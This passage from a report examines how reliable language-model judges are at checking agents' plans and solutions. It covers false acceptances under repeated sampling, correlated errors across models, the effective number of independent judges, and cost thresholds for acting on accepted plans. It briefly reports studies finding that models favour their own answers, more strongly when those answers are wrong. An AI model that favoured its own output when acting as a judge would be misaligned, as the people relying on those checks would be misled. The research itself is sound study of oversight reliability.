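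*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) reports the same effect in programming. Models wrote at least 200 solutions to each of a set of small coding tasks. The tasks' ordinary tests acted as the judge, and a much larger hidden set of tests showed which accepted programs worked. The share of accepted programs that were wrong rose with the number of attempts, steeply for some models and gradually for others. Most easy tasks had an accepted solution after a few attempts, so later acceptances came mainly from hard tasks. The paper concludes that false acceptances limit how well a weak model can perform, no matter how many solutions it samples.

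A language model judge can miss the same flaws every time, just as a fixed set of tests misses the same bugs. Suppose 10% of a generator's proposals are sound, 81% have flaws the judge always catches, and 9% have flaws it never catches. A search that continues until the judge accepts a proposal will end with a flawed decomposition 9 times in 19. Asking the same judge again doesn't help, because it will miss the same flaws. In the 2023 Blocksworld loop, GPT-4 ran at a setting meant to make its output repeatable, so a second judgment of the same plan would have been nearly identical to the first. Revision can make the problem worse, as it did in the olympiad pipeline.

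### Judging one's own work

A judge's blind spots matter most when the model that wrote the answer shares them, most obviously when a model judges its own answers. Lu, Teehan and colleagues found that judges were most useful on answers from a different family of models, less useful on answers from their own family, and least useful on their own answers. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their family. When the judge and the writer were different models, the judge accepted more wrong answers the more similar the two models' solutions were.

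Part of the explanation may be that strong models have already checked their work. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of those by older model families. The model missed the remaining mistakes on its first check, so a second check by the same model would catch few of them.

Models may also favour their own answers. In tests on medical images, *Verification Mirage* (2026) found that models accepted their own answers more readily than other models' answers, and that on average this preference was stronger when the answers were wrong. Favouritism is hard to distinguish from incompetence, because a judge that would get a question wrong is likely to approve the same wrong answer whoever wrote it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) controls for this by adding a baseline for the judge's quality to four earlier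 tests of self-preference. Under either explanation, the remedy for an agent is to have a different model do the judging.

### How different are different models?

Errors by models from different companies are less independent than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of several hundred models. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and used different designs.

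*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports the test closest to this report's subject, on textual entailment. Nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of passages and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time.

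Kohli converts the overlap into a number of independent judges:

effective judges = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the judges always fail together. With n = 9 and ρ = 0.39, the panel was equivalent to 2.2 judges with unrelated errors. But the test's correct answer was the one most of 100 people chose, so if the models share a stricter or looser idea of what "follows" means than those people, the resulting disagreements count as shared errors.

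The problem persists in current models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two responses in 400 cases. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made the three equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. These figures imply that when one model is wrong, each of the others is wrong on the same case about 60% of the time, compared with about 8% if their errors were independent. The majority was right 93.3% of the time. Adding weaker models raised the effective number of judges to 3.8 because their votes were more independent, but lowered the majority's accuracy to 91.5% because those votes were less accurate. On a second dataset, about safety, the mixed panel did best.

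Suppose an agent accepts a proposed decomposition only if two judges approve it. Each judge approves 90% of sound proposals and 20% of flawed ones, and 27% of proposals are sound.

| | Sound accepted | Flawed accepted | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 90% | 20% | 62% |
| Two judges, correlation 0.56 | 86% | 13% | 71% |
| Two judges, independent | 81% | 4% | 88% |

A second judge whose errors overlap with the first's to a realistic degree is still worth having, like the second vote in Gemini's Blocksworld loop, but it gives only about a third of the improvement we would expect if their errors were independent.

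Voting can work better when wrong answers vary. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) used agreement across different models to choose among 12 candidate solutions to each problem. This method beat a single model acting as judge on every benchmark tested that still left room for improvement. Two models that both get a calculation wrong will often reach different numbers, so agreement is evidence that an answer is right. But when the only verdicts are "sufficient" and "not sufficient", two judges that are both wrong always agree. Voting can hurt when there are few options and models tend to choose the same wrong one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

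Filtering judgments by confidence may not remove shared errors. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) examined science questions that GPT-4.1 and Claude models both got wrong. When the models chose the same wrong answer, each tended to repeat it consistently across runs. The sample is tiny, with only about a dozen shared wrong answers in one comparison. Hossain and colleagues recommend measuring directly how much the judges' errors overlap, by running them on a small set of examples with trusted labels before relying on their agreement.

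### Which error a deployment can afford

Ramani and colleagues suggest favouring recall in exploratory and creative work, where losing a good idea costs more than considering a bad one. Precision matters more where people need to rely on the result. Costs make this more exact. If acting on a flawed decomposition loses c times what acting on a sound one gains, acting pays only when

p > c / (1 + c)

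At c = 1 the agent needs p above 50%, at c = 4 above 80%, and at c = 8 above 89%. The plans GPT-4 accepted in 2023 were worth acting on only if a bad plan lost less than 1.4 times what a good one gained. If one flawed decomposition ruins the whole tree, the limit with GPT-5's precision is 28 for a tree of ten decompositions and 2.4 for a tree of a hundred. In Stroebl and colleagues' coding experiments, the best number of attempts at c = 4 was five or fewer for all four models they tested this way, and it was zero when c was high enough.

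False rejection does little harm in a system with many candidates, such as the question-answering program TreeWise, but serious harm when an agent has only one plan. It is also seriously harmful in an emergency, when having no plan may be worse than having an imperfect one.

False acceptance does little harm if a later check catches the error in time. An engineer who reviews a draft goal model can delete a bad link, and a Lean sketch with a false lemma fails when nobody can prove the lemma. An agent that sends payments, deletes files or controls machinery may do damage before anything catches the error. A strict judge is better for these agents, with a person to review what it rejects and a limit on retries.
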